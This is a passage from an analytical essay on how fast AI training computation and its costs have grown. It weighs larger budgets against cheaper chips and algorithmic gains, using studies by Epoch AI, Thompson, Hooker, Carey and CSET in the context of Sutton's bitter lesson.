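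Training a model for 90 days on a $300 million cluster therefore uses up about $24 million of the cluster's value. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, which somebody had to raise in advance. They estimate that the run itself cost $40 million, which covers electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up.

Under this method, the estimated cost of training would fall almost to zero if chips stopped improving, because old chips would hold their value. In practice, owners would still write the hardware off as it wore out. But the depreciation rate has little effect on how fast costs grow. Cottier and colleagues also estimated costs by multiplying chip-hours by rental prices. These estimates were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate.

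### Growth before and after 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of the computation used to train 123 notable systems going back to 1952. Before 2010, training computation doubled about every 20 months, or grew 1.5-fold a year, roughly in line with Moore's law. OpenAI found a similar pace for 1959 to 2012 and noted that booms and busts in AI funding hardly show up in the data. One would expect this if growth came mostly from falling prices and little from larger budgets.

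After 2010, training computation grew about fourfold a year, doubling roughly every six months. Growth in computation per dollar has not sped up to match. It has recently been 49 percent a year, almost exactly the rate at which training computation grew before 2010, so with flat budgets the training runs of the 2020s would have grown about as fast as those of the 1980s.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis reported an even faster rise. Training computation grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase. OpenAI attributed some of the growth to GPUs and TPUs, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It believed the largest runs of the time used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars. The analysis appeared ten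 months before Sutton named the falling price of computation as the ultimate reason for the bitter lesson.

Larger budgets alone would not have produced the growth in training compute. Hernandez and Brown split the same trend into Moore's law and a combined term for spending and parallel computing, because they could not separate the last two. In a fixed time, a researcher's budget limits how many GPUs are available, but the state of the science limits how many can usefully work on one model. Until 2014, most researchers used between one and eight GPUs because they lacked the software to coordinate more. For the next two years, using more than about a hundred brought diminishing returns. Researchers could not have spent some of the later growth in budgets productively in earlier years.

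Later estimates cast doubt on the 300,000-fold figure. Epoch AI treated AlphaGo Zero as an outlier because most of its computation went into simulating games, and now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20 operations, about 200 times fewer than OpenAI's total implies. The rapid pace of growth is better supported than the total. Google's translation system GNMT used 14,000 times as much computation as AlexNet had four years earlier, an increase of about elevenfold a year.

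Lyzhov (2021) argued in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* that growth had practically stopped, with less than one doubling of the computation used in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021. This argument relied on estimates from the time, which put the computation used for GPT-3 in 2020 at only 1.5 times that used for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's current figures put it at almost 500 times.

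| Estimate | Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | All notable systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5-fold |
| OpenAI | Largest runs | 2012–2018 | About 10-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All notable systems | 2010–2022 | About 4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at any time | 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold |
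| Epoch AI | Leading language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold |

The 2.3-fold estimate comes from fewer than twenty models, and Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that these formed a separate group. The last estimate has a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. Growth at the frontier slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until their runs reached about 10^22 operations and needed large dedicated clusters.

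### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI estimated how fast each part of the computation formula grew for models since 2018 that were among the ten largest when they appeared.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

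The shares count doublings. Suppose a run grows 16-fold because its chips are twice as fast and there are eight times as many. Speed supplied one doubling and the number of chips supplied three, so their shares are 25 and 75 percent. Logarithms do the same for growth rates that aren't whole doublings:

share of chip speed = ln 1.41 ÷ (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 0.344 ÷ 1.294 = 27%

The three rates multiply to 3.65-fold growth a year, less than the 4.17-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. They differ because the data missing for each model vary. Among models with data on all three factors, the product grows 4.27-fold a year. Utilization may also have contributed 7 percent of the growth, since it rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates.

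If the data begin in 2017, the estimated growth in chip speed is 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.41-fold. This is probably because the earliest runs in that data used chips without the matrix instruction that Nvidia introduced that year, so the faster rate includes a one-time gain.

Speed per chip is different from price-performance, so the 27 percent can't be treated as the contribution of cheaper computation and the rest as the contribution of larger budgets. The H100 was much faster than the A100, but most of the extra speed came with a higher price. Chips can also get cheaper without getting faster. If their price halves, a company can use twice as many for the same money, and the saving appears in the table as a larger number of chips.

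Longer training also costs more on rented chips, where a run that takes twice as long costs twice as much. A company that owns its chips can double the computation by running them for twice as long, without buying more, although this uses up twice as much of the hardware's life. Companies will wait only so long for a run to finish, which matters for forecasts. If the cost of a chip-hour had stayed constant, the cost of a run would have grown by a factor of 1.69 × 1.53, or about 2.6, each year.

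### What the runs cost

Cottier and colleagues measured the growth in cost more directly, using 41 models that were among the ten largest at their release between late 2015 and the end of 2023. The cost of the final training run rose 2.4-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on hardware rental prices rose 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost outsiders can only guess, raised the rate to about threefold.

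Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. This need not conflict with the older figure, which covers about eight years when game-playing and image models were often among the largest. Epoch AI gives the newer figure alongside its trend for language models since 2020.

The price series provides a check on the newer figure. Dividing the growth of computation by that of price-performance should give the growth in budgets:

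5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

That is very close to 3.5. Measured in doublings, larger budgets therefore account for about 75 percent of the growth in computation, and better price-performance for about 25 percent. Given the uncertainty in both rates, the budget share could be between 63 and 83 percent. If the bitter lesson is read as a claim about price, Sutton's premise accounts for roughly a quarter of the recent growth.

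Individual training runs show a similar pattern. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for two OpenAI models and for Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok 4's training run is the largest with a public estimate.

| Model | Released | Operations | Cost of the run (2023 dollars) | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | 5.3 × 10^17 |
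| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | 1.0 × 10^18 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training computation rose 1,600-fold and its cost rose 250-fold, so each dollar bought about 6.5 times as many operations, an increase of 44 percent a year. At GPT-3's cost per operation, training Grok 4 would have cost about $3.2 billion. A company with GPT-3's budget of $2 million could have bought about 2 × 10^24 operations in 2025, slightly fewer than OpenAI used for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in 2022.

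The close match with 49 percent is partly luck, because Epoch AI rounds most costs to one digit and operations per dollar vary widely between models of the same period. GPT-2, from 2019, was trained at 4.8 × 10^17 operations per dollar, three times as many as GPT-3 a year later. If the comparison started from GPT-2, operations per dollar would appear to have only doubled in six years.

Cottier and colleagues also break down the cost of a training run. On average, accelerators account for 44 percent, the rest of the servers for 29 percent, the network between them for 17 percent and energy for 9 percent. If the price of electricity doubled, a typical run would cost 9 percent more, so Brooks's argument about power matters little for training costs. The breakdown also shows a weakness in the check above, which uses prices for accelerators only. If servers and networks get cheaper more slowly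 than accelerators, budgets had to grow by more than 3.4-fold a year.

### A 10,000-fold increase, with budgets or prices frozen

In Epoch AI's trend for the five largest language models, training computation has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. The increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is smaller, mainly because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. A 10,000-fold increase takes ln(10,000) / ln(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor.

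| Case | Growth per year | Time for a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trend | 5-fold | 5.7 years |
| Budgets frozen, price-performance still improving | 1.49-fold | 23 years |
| Prices frozen, budgets still growing | 3.4-fold | 7.6 years |

Over the 5.7 years of the actual trend, larger budgets multiplied the computation used in training runs by about 1,000, and better price-performance multiplied it by about 10. Companies would have reached the same amount of computation about two years later if computation had not become cheaper, and in about 2043 if budgets had not grown.

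These calculations combine trends from different years. The computation trend starts in 2020, while the 49 percent rate comes from chips sold between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's older price study, which ended in 2021, found doubling times of 2.1 to 2.5 years for 32-bit arithmetic. At those rates, the frozen-budget case would take 28 to 33 years. However, the comparison between Nvidia's P100 and GB300, which covers 2016 to 2025, also gave 49 percent a year. The choice of rate therefore changes the result by about a decade, but budgets remain by far the larger factor.

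Whether gains can be repeated matters more in the long run. Price-performance improved by 23 percent a year from the P100 to the GB300, excluding the jump from the matrix instruction. At that rate, it would take 44 years for a fixed budget to buy 10,000 times as much computation. If price-performance doubled only every twenty years, Brooks's figure for chips, it would take 266 years. Price-performance has improved much faster than that, but far too slowly to make the training runs of the 2020s possible without larger budgets.

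### Computation outside the final run

All these estimates cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also run experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that disclosed their spending when they went public.

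| Company | Period of spending | Research computation | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI total is partly a projection, because it comes from documents the company showed investors before the year ended. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Even so, their shares of spending are lower than researchers had expected. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final run, but OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research computation as on final runs.

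A company can make its final training run several times larger without spending more, by moving chips away from experiments. It can also keep the final run small while its total budget grows rapidly. OpenAI seems to have done this with GPT-5, which broke the company's pattern of using about 100 times more training computation for each numbered generation. The size of that run doesn't reflect the large increase in OpenAI's spending.

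Total spending is harder to distort in this way. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent $433 million on computation in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The 3.4-fold growth implied by the training data falls between these two rates, though the spending totals presumably include the cost of serving customers as well as research.

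### Whether budgets would have grown without cheaper chips

A large assumption in the frozen-price case is that companies would have increased their spending just as quickly if each dollar had bought less computation. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more computation, and computation produces better AI. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from an annual rate of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion by August 2026. Cheaper chips strengthen each cycle of this loop because the same revenue buys a larger improvement. Some of the budget growth in the accounts may therefore be an indirect effect of falling prices.

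If computation had stopped getting cheaper, budgets could also have grown faster. A company determined to match a rival's model has to buy a certain amount of computation, and if the price doubles, so does its spending. A company that stops when the next run no longer seems worth the money would buy less, and might spend less in total. Training records can't show which kind of company is more common, because prices were falling throughout the period they cover.

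The price of computation also depends on budgets. Hooker argued in 2020 that companies develop a new chip only for uses they are already sure of. Without AI developers' spending, Nvidia would have had less reason to design chips around matrix multiplication, and price-performance might have improved more slowly. So even 23 years could be too optimistic for the frozen-budget case.

In the decades before 2012, the price of computation kept falling, yet budgets for training AI systems barely grew, which suggests that cheaper chips were not enough to make people spend more. Spending rose sharply only when researchers had deep learning, a method that clearly improved with more computation.

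Whether cheaper chips were necessary is harder to judge, and GPT-4 is probably the best case to consider. OpenAI earned only about $28 million in 2022, the year before it released the model, so others had to pay for the hardware, about $800 million worth, long before sales could justify it. At GPT-3's cost per operation, the hardware would have cost roughly $2.7 billion. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, would have had to commit that money before ChatGPT had shown that many people wanted such a product.

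## Statistical studies: how much progress depends on more computation

Companies kept raising their budgets because they expected more computation to give them better models. It usually does, but each further improvement takes far more computation than the last. In many fields the relation is roughly logarithmic:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

The constant b is the gain from ten times as much computation. A program gains b when its computation rises from 1 unit to 10, and b again when it rises from 10 to 100, although the second step takes ten times as many extra units. If computation grows by a factor of g every year, the yearly gain is b × log₁₀(g), so steady progress requires computation to keep growing exponentially at the same rate.

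Computation equals dollars spent times operations per dollar, so the gain has two parts:

yearly gain = b × log₁₀(budget growth) + b × log₁₀(price-performance growth)

Cheaper computing has recently accounted for about a quarter of the growth in computation used for leading language models, so by this formula it accounts for about a quarter of the gain. If budgets stopped growing, each gain of b would take 5.8 years instead of 1.4.

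Language models follow a slightly different curve. Their loss, which measures how badly they predict text, approaches a floor as computation grows:

loss − floor = k × computation^(−α)

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured α at 0.093 for small models. At that value, ten times the computation removes 19 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times the computation. A 2022 study that they cite put α at 0.154, at which halving that loss would take about 90 times the computation. Returns diminish at either value, but how fast is uncertain.

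According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains from scaling have been predictable across a millionfold range of model sizes, though this is not guaranteed to continue. Lower prediction error may also be of little value to customers. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements matched the trend.

### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) looked for the logarithmic pattern in five fields. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, also led the 2020 study of deep learning's rising costs.

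For chess, they collected programs from 1957 to 2019 and compared their Elo ratings, which predict results between players, with the number of positions each program examined per second. For Go, they used operations per second since 1990. The weather data are the US weather agency's temperature forecast errors. The protein data come from a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, and the oil data come from BP's exploratory offshore wells. In each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

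| Field | Data points | Effect of ten times the computation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 22 | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

The last column is the basis for their claim that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these fields.

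A chess player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80 percent. The computing power of chess programs grew by an average of 38 percent a year, so the yearly gain from computation was:

242 × log₁₀(1.38) = 242 × 0.14 ≈ 34 Elo points

The programs actually gained 37.6 points a year, which leaves fewer than four for everything other than computing power. If computing power had doubled only every twenty years, Brooks's figure for chips, the same formula would give 3.6 points a year, and programmers would have waited over nine years for the gain they had been getting each year from more computing power.

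Thompson and colleagues conclude that progress in many fields is becoming "economically tenuous" as Moore's law breaks down, because exponential growth in computation would then require exponential growth in spending. Some of that growth in spending had already happened. By their rough estimate, the computer that ran AlphaGo in 2016 had 7,500 times the power of Deep Blue. Better chips account for a factor of 100, and more processors for the remaining factor of 75. So even after two decades of Moore's law, nearly half of the growth, measured in doublings, came from using more processors.

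In chess, by contrast, the cost of the hardware peaked with Deep Blue in 1997 and then fell, but programs kept improving. By 2021 the best one was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. This is the closest example in the data to progress on a shrinking budget, and it fits very well with Sutton's premise that computation keeps getting cheaper.

### Did computation cause the gains?

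Algorithms improved during the same decades that computers got faster, and a regression that includes only computing power can't separate their effects. The calendar year alone explains 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of computing power in the weather data, and 88 percent in chess. The effect of anything else that improved steadily over those years, including programmers' skill, would therefore look like an effect of computation.

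A stricter test is whether programs with larger increases in computing power over their predecessors also improved more. In chess, this test lowers the estimated gain from ten times the computation from 242 Elo points to 93, and computing power explains only 3 percent of the variation. The estimate for Go changes much less, to 209 points, but the share of variation explained by computing power falls to 24 percent. For weather, the effect is statistically significant only for forecasts three days ahead.

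Thompson and his coauthors reply that designers need time to exploit new hardware, so a test for immediate effects will understate how much it helps. They rely more on experiments. The weather agency, for instance, can run a forecasting model for two hours instead of the usual one and see whether the forecast improves. They also argue that organizations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines if they had doubted that computation helped.

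Computation almost certainly helps, but it is harder to determine how much it helps when the method stays the same. When IBM's engineers planned Deep Blue, they expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points. At that rate, computation would account for 28 of the 37.6 points gained each year, compared with only 13 under the stricter test.

Positions per second also partly measures software, because a better-written program examines more positions on the same machine. The study cites a result that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. That result is hard to reconcile with a share of 12 percent for everything except computation.

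The protein data include something close to a controlled experiment, in which the team behind the prediction program Rosetta@home ran it with varying amounts of computation. On the hardest proteins, ten times the computation improved the score by 3 percent according to the study's text, but by only 0.3 points out of 100 in its regression table. Across different programs, the same increase in computation is associated with a gain of 6.7 points, more than twice either figure. Most of that larger gain probably came from new methods, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, that could make good use of the computation.

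The oil result deserves the least weight. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies but dropped all except BP because the data for the others were sparse or implausible. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase would have raised its success rate by 228 points. The estimate makes sense only if the rate would otherwise have fallen by a similar amount as the easy wells ran out.

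The range of 49 to 94 percent is therefore too high, for at least some of the fields, as a measure of what faster hardware does by itself. But as the paper states, the range includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the hardware, and Sutton's account of speech recognition relies on the same combination of hardware and algorithms.

### The warning about deep learning

In 2020, Thompson and colleagues had applied a similar analysis to deep learning and judged that the growth in its computation would quickly become unsustainable. On the Alignment Forum, the writer Gwern criticized them for estimating how performance scales while ignoring nearly all the earlier research on scaling. Another reader objected that several papers from that research appear in the study's tables, but Gwern did not accept this.

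The growth continued for at least five more years. Thompson and his coauthors were right that costs would climb steeply but underestimated how much companies would pay.

Thompson's later work attributes most of the subsequent progress to computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separate the performance of language models into the effects of computation, general algorithmic progress and advantages specific to one company. The company effects explain 14 to 18 percent of the differences between models, so some developers get considerably more from the same computation. At the frontier, however, training computation grew about 5,000-fold in their data, and the effect of this growth outweighed the other two.

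### The price of a fixed result

If computation stopped getting cheaper, researchers could still try to find ways to use less of it. Hernandez and Brown had measured such savings in training image classifiers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the price of running a model that reaches a given score, which is of more interest to customers.

They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. The number of tokens matters because reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can cost less per token but more per answer. The tests were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). The main analysis includes only models that, when released, had a better score or a lower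 price than every earlier model.

The price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science test and 11.7-fold on the mathematics test. The estimate for software was 4.7-fold, but it is based on so few models that the data are also consistent with no fall.

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Companies that host them compete on the same product and can't charge much above cost, so their prices should follow technical progress more closely. The researchers divided out a 30 percent yearly fall in hardware costs to estimate the contribution of better methods. The difference between open models and all models gave them a rough estimate of the effect of competition.

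| Test | Total yearly fall in price | Cheaper hardware | Better methods | Competition and other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 5.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Mathematics | 11.7-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |

Measured in doublings, cheaper hardware accounts for only 21 percent of the fall in price on the science test and 15 percent on the mathematics test. Better methods have therefore done much more than cheaper hardware to reduce what customers pay for the same answers.

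The threefold figure is uncertain, though. Its 90 percent interval on the science test runs from 1.5 to 6.8. If the analysis includes every open-weight model, the price on that test falls only 1.2-fold a year, less than better hardware alone should have produced. The paper suggests that many developers had goals other than a cheap score on this test, such as speed.

Some of the threefold yearly saving from "better methods" comes from larger training budgets, which the price of running a model doesn't show. A developer can train a small model for much longer, so that it costs more to build and less to run. The small model can also be trained on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, but somebody has to pay for the large model first. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* partly attributes the shrinking of leading models after 2023 to sudden demand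 for AI products, which made cheap operation more important.

The top-scoring models on these tests cost 3 to 18 times more to run each year, because they were larger or reasoned for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant, progress was about half as fast on the science test and slowed much less on the other two.

### Algorithms that need scale

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from over 200 models that training algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If a small laboratory could get all of that gain, the price of computation would matter much less, but the 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues casts doubt on whether it could.

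They first took a small modern language model built as a Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's chatbots, and replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent. For each replacement, they measured how much extra computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the individual savings, including the switch from the older LSTM design, would give a factor of 21.7, but the combined saving was only a factor of 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap. Generous estimates for better data and other changes bring the total to a factor of about 76, roughly 1/290 of the figure from Ho and colleagues.

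To find the missing gains, they trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply than the LSTM's as computation increased, so its advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range they tested.

A difference in steepness has a large effect over many orders of magnitude of computation. Suppose an old method has α = 0.08, a new one has α = 0.10, and they perform equally well with some small amount of computation. The new method needs 10^4 times that amount to match the old one at 10^5 times, a tenfold saving. It needs 10^8 times to match the old one at 10^10 times, so the saving grows to a hundredfold without any further invention.

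Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the 2023 point on the trend for notable models (the very largest runs that year used far more), the switch to Transformers saves a factor of about 350. Another 3.7 comes from what researchers call Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. This also saves more in larger runs. With 2.6 for the remaining improvements, the total is:

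352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Measured in doublings, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of this. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, the decade's algorithmic progress may have been worth a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give in ten years.

It also becomes hard to say how fast algorithms are improving, because the rate depends on which algorithm they are compared with. For example, Transformers that activate only part of the network for each token need about half as much computation as ordinary Transformers at any size. In a series of ever larger models of this kind, efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all compared with ordinary Transformers.

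These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by current standards, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling estimates from small models unreliable. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on Transformers. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in steepness is 25 percent larger or smaller, but the total could change substantially. It also differs from the estimate by Ho and colleagues by a factor of 6.5, which remains unexplained.

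### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, who has had doubts about future supplies of computation since 2020, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between computation and performance is weakening. Her main evidence is that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 percent as many parameters.

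Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, made the same comparisons and also examined two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. The best model with under 13 billion parameters improved rapidly and outscored a growing number of larger models. She concedes to Sutton that size is "the most de-risked tool we have to unlock new gains", and says that building a bigger model fits a company's quarterly planning better than searching for a new technique. But she thinks the bitter lesson can't explain why some smaller models outscore larger ones.

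The number of parameters is a poor measure of computation, however. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much computation to train as a 176-billion-parameter one if it is trained on 22 times as much text. *Scaling AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, gives this as the reason BLOOM was not among the best models despite its size. The small models in Hooker's pairs are also newer. Her comparisons are good evidence that developers learned to do more with fewer parameters, but they don't show that a developer at any given time would have done better with less computation.

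At any given time, the largest models have tended to perform best. Hooker concedes this in the slides of a 2025 lecture, writing that it is "very clear" that the largest models rank higher on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The highest-ranked model whose size was public had 685 billion parameters.

Hooker also reports, in *The changing space of optimization*, that engineers can delete 90 percent of the weights in one image-recognition network after training and lose only about 3 percent of its performance. In her account, most of the weights are used to memorize rare examples. In another experiment, a model trained on a well-chosen 30 percent of its data did better than one trained on all of it. These results suggest that current methods waste computation, which leaves plenty of room for better methods.

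She is also right that the smooth curves describe loss better than they describe useful abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39 percent of cases. A company can therefore be fairly confident that a larger run will lower the loss without knowing which abilities it will improve.

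Hooker expects progress to come from better data, synthetic examples and more work at the time a model answers. Several of these need a lot of computation. One of her examples improves results by generating up to five answers and combining the best, which takes up to five times the computation per question. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes how the industry's idea of scaling has moved from parameters to data, then to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. What Hooker calls the slow death of scaling is largely the end of one way to use computation, making models bigger, and Sutton never said that computation had to be used that way.

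Hooker has since started a company, Adaption Labs, based on her view. Fortune (2026) describes it as a bet against the industry's reliance on scale. The company aims to build models that keep learning without expensive retraining.

### Whose side the algorithms are on

The largest algorithmic gains in language modeling did not come from building in knowledge of the task, which would have counted against the bitter lesson. A Transformer has no built-in rules of grammar, and Chinchilla scaling is a rule for dividing computation between model size and training data. Both help more as computation grows, so they are the kind of method Sutton recommends.

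Data selection fits Sutton's thesis less well, because people have to judge which text is worth learning from. Gundlach and colleagues cite a dataset whose makers claim a tenfold gain in efficiency, although most of the older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of three of one another. Human judgment improves efficiency here, but it doesn't obviously get in the way of using more computation later, which was Sutton's complaint about hand-built chess and speech programs.

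The gains do make progress less dependent on the price of chips. If budgets stayed fixed and price-performance kept growing by 49 percent a year, a 10,000-fold increase in computation would take 23 years. If algorithms also became 2.1 times as efficient each year, the average rate in the 2025 study's reconstruction, developers would get the equivalent in about eight years.

But that rate comes from a period when the computation used to train notable models was growing fourfold a year. For a laboratory limited to small training runs, efficiency grew only about 1.3-fold a year, and the wait would be closer to 14 years. A halt in the growth of computation would therefore also slow algorithmic progress. It could also make new methods harder to discover, because an idea that helps only in very large training runs may look useless in a small experiment.

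## Forecasts that growth in computation would stop, and how they fared

Larger budgets account for about three quarters of the recent growth in training computation, and no company can keep more than tripling its budget every year. The objection to Sutton's thesis therefore no longer depends on the end of Moore's law, because growth could also stop if developers run out of money, chips, electricity or time. Researchers have been calculating since 2018 when that would happen, and enough of the dates they predicted have passed to check their reasoning.

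### Carey's limit of 2018

Two months after OpenAI described its trend of training runs doubling every 3.4 months, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anybody could afford it:

years left = log₁₀(spending limit ÷ current cost) × years for the cost to grow tenfold

Carey estimated that the largest training run at the time, for AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million. The computation used in the largest runs was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the computation a dollar buys would take 4 to 12 years to grow tenfold. The cost of the largest run would therefore grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

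Carey set the limit for a company at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development in a year. That is 2,000 times the starting cost, or 3.3 tenfold increases, which would take 3.7 to 4.6 years. The US government might spend 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion, the same share it had spent on the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that limit in five to six years. If specialized chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, the trend could continue for three or four more years. Overall, Carey estimated that the trend could continue for "at most 3.5-10 years".

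*On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 blog post that cites Sutton's new essay, gives Carey's limit for companies as roughly two and a half years, which is his original figure minus the year and a half that had passed since AlphaGo Zero. Both figures imply that companies would have had to abandon the trend by about 2022.

Companies abandoned the trend sooner. Lyzhov argued in 2021 that it had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. But companies had not run out of money, since even Grok 4's training run, at about $500 million, cost only a fortieth of Carey's $20 billion limit for a company. Training computation kept growing, but four- or fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Carey was right that the trend could not last, and his limits may still matter at the slower pace. If the cost of a run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach $20 billion in mid-2028 and $200 billion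 in 2030.

The optimists of 2018 did worse. According to Carey, Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years. Five years of tenfold annual growth from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero would have produced a training run of about 1.6 × 10^28 operations, hundreds of times the size of GPT-4's. *On AI and Compute* gave the best forecast, a run of roughly 10^25 operations within five years even if growth slowed. GPT-4 appeared four years later and used 2.1 × 10^25.

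### CSET's limit of 2022

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022) of CSET repeated the exercise in a report with the same title as OpenAI's, *AI and Compute*. They measured computation in petaFLOPS-days, each of which is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Renting Google's TPUs for that much work cost about $450 if the chips always ran at peak speed.

If OpenAI's trend had continued, the largest training run at the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. Lohn and Musser then extended the trend, assuming constant prices.

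| The largest run would cost as much as | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, as a share of GDP | About $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The entire US economy | US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper computation would have only slightly delayed the date when the largest run cost as much as US GDP. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of the largest run would double every four months instead of every 3.4, and would match US GDP in May 2027. If computation per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI has since measured, that date would be only another month or two later.

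Lohn and Musser's second argument was about the supply of chips, which they estimated at 35 million accelerators reaching data centers each year. If the trend had continued, a single training run at the end of 2025 would have needed all of them for three years, and ten times as many chips would have delayed this by only a year. Their estimate was probably far too high. They inferred from Nvidia's revenue that about 28 million of its GPUs went to data centers annually, while Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) cites a figure of 2.64 million for 2022. But they also treated the supply as fixed. A reader of *On AI and Compute* had pointed out in 2019 that manufacturers would build more factories if a new use of processors brought in enough money.

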